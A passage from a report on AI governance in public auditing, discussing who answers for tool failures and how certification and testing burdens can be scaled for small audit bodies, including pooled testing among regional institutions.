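| The tool misses a type of irregularity that nobody tested | The institution, by testing it before approval | Certification report |
| Accuracy falls after an unannounced model change | The supplier, by giving notice | Version log |

### The burden on small institutions

A national audit court may have its own developers and lawyers, but a regional body may have only a few dozen staff. Certifying each use, keeping logs, training auditors and corroborating every result could take more time than the tool saves. Auditors might then give up on useful tools or use unapproved ones in secret. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) warns that excessive documentation can divert time from work that would improve the audit more.

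The usual reply is that the rules should be proportionate to the risk. ASOCEX allows a smaller body to assign oversight of AI to its existing IT and security committee, and asks for a combination of safeguards that suits the intended use. The FRC accepts less documentation about a research tool if the auditor checks all its output against the cited sources. IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026), based on consultation with firms and regulators, also calls for scalable guidance that firms of all sizes can apply.

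Proportionality allows an audit body with 30 auditors to have fewer committees, forms and approved uses than one with 3,000, but both need the same number of test cases to support a claim about accuracy. Small bodies could share the testing. Spain's regional audit bodies, for example, could pool closed procurement cases to test one tool, and each could then check a smaller local sample for differences in law and paperwork. Until such a test exists, a small body can limit the tool to tasks where an auditor checks every answer against its source, such as finding dates and amounts in a contract.
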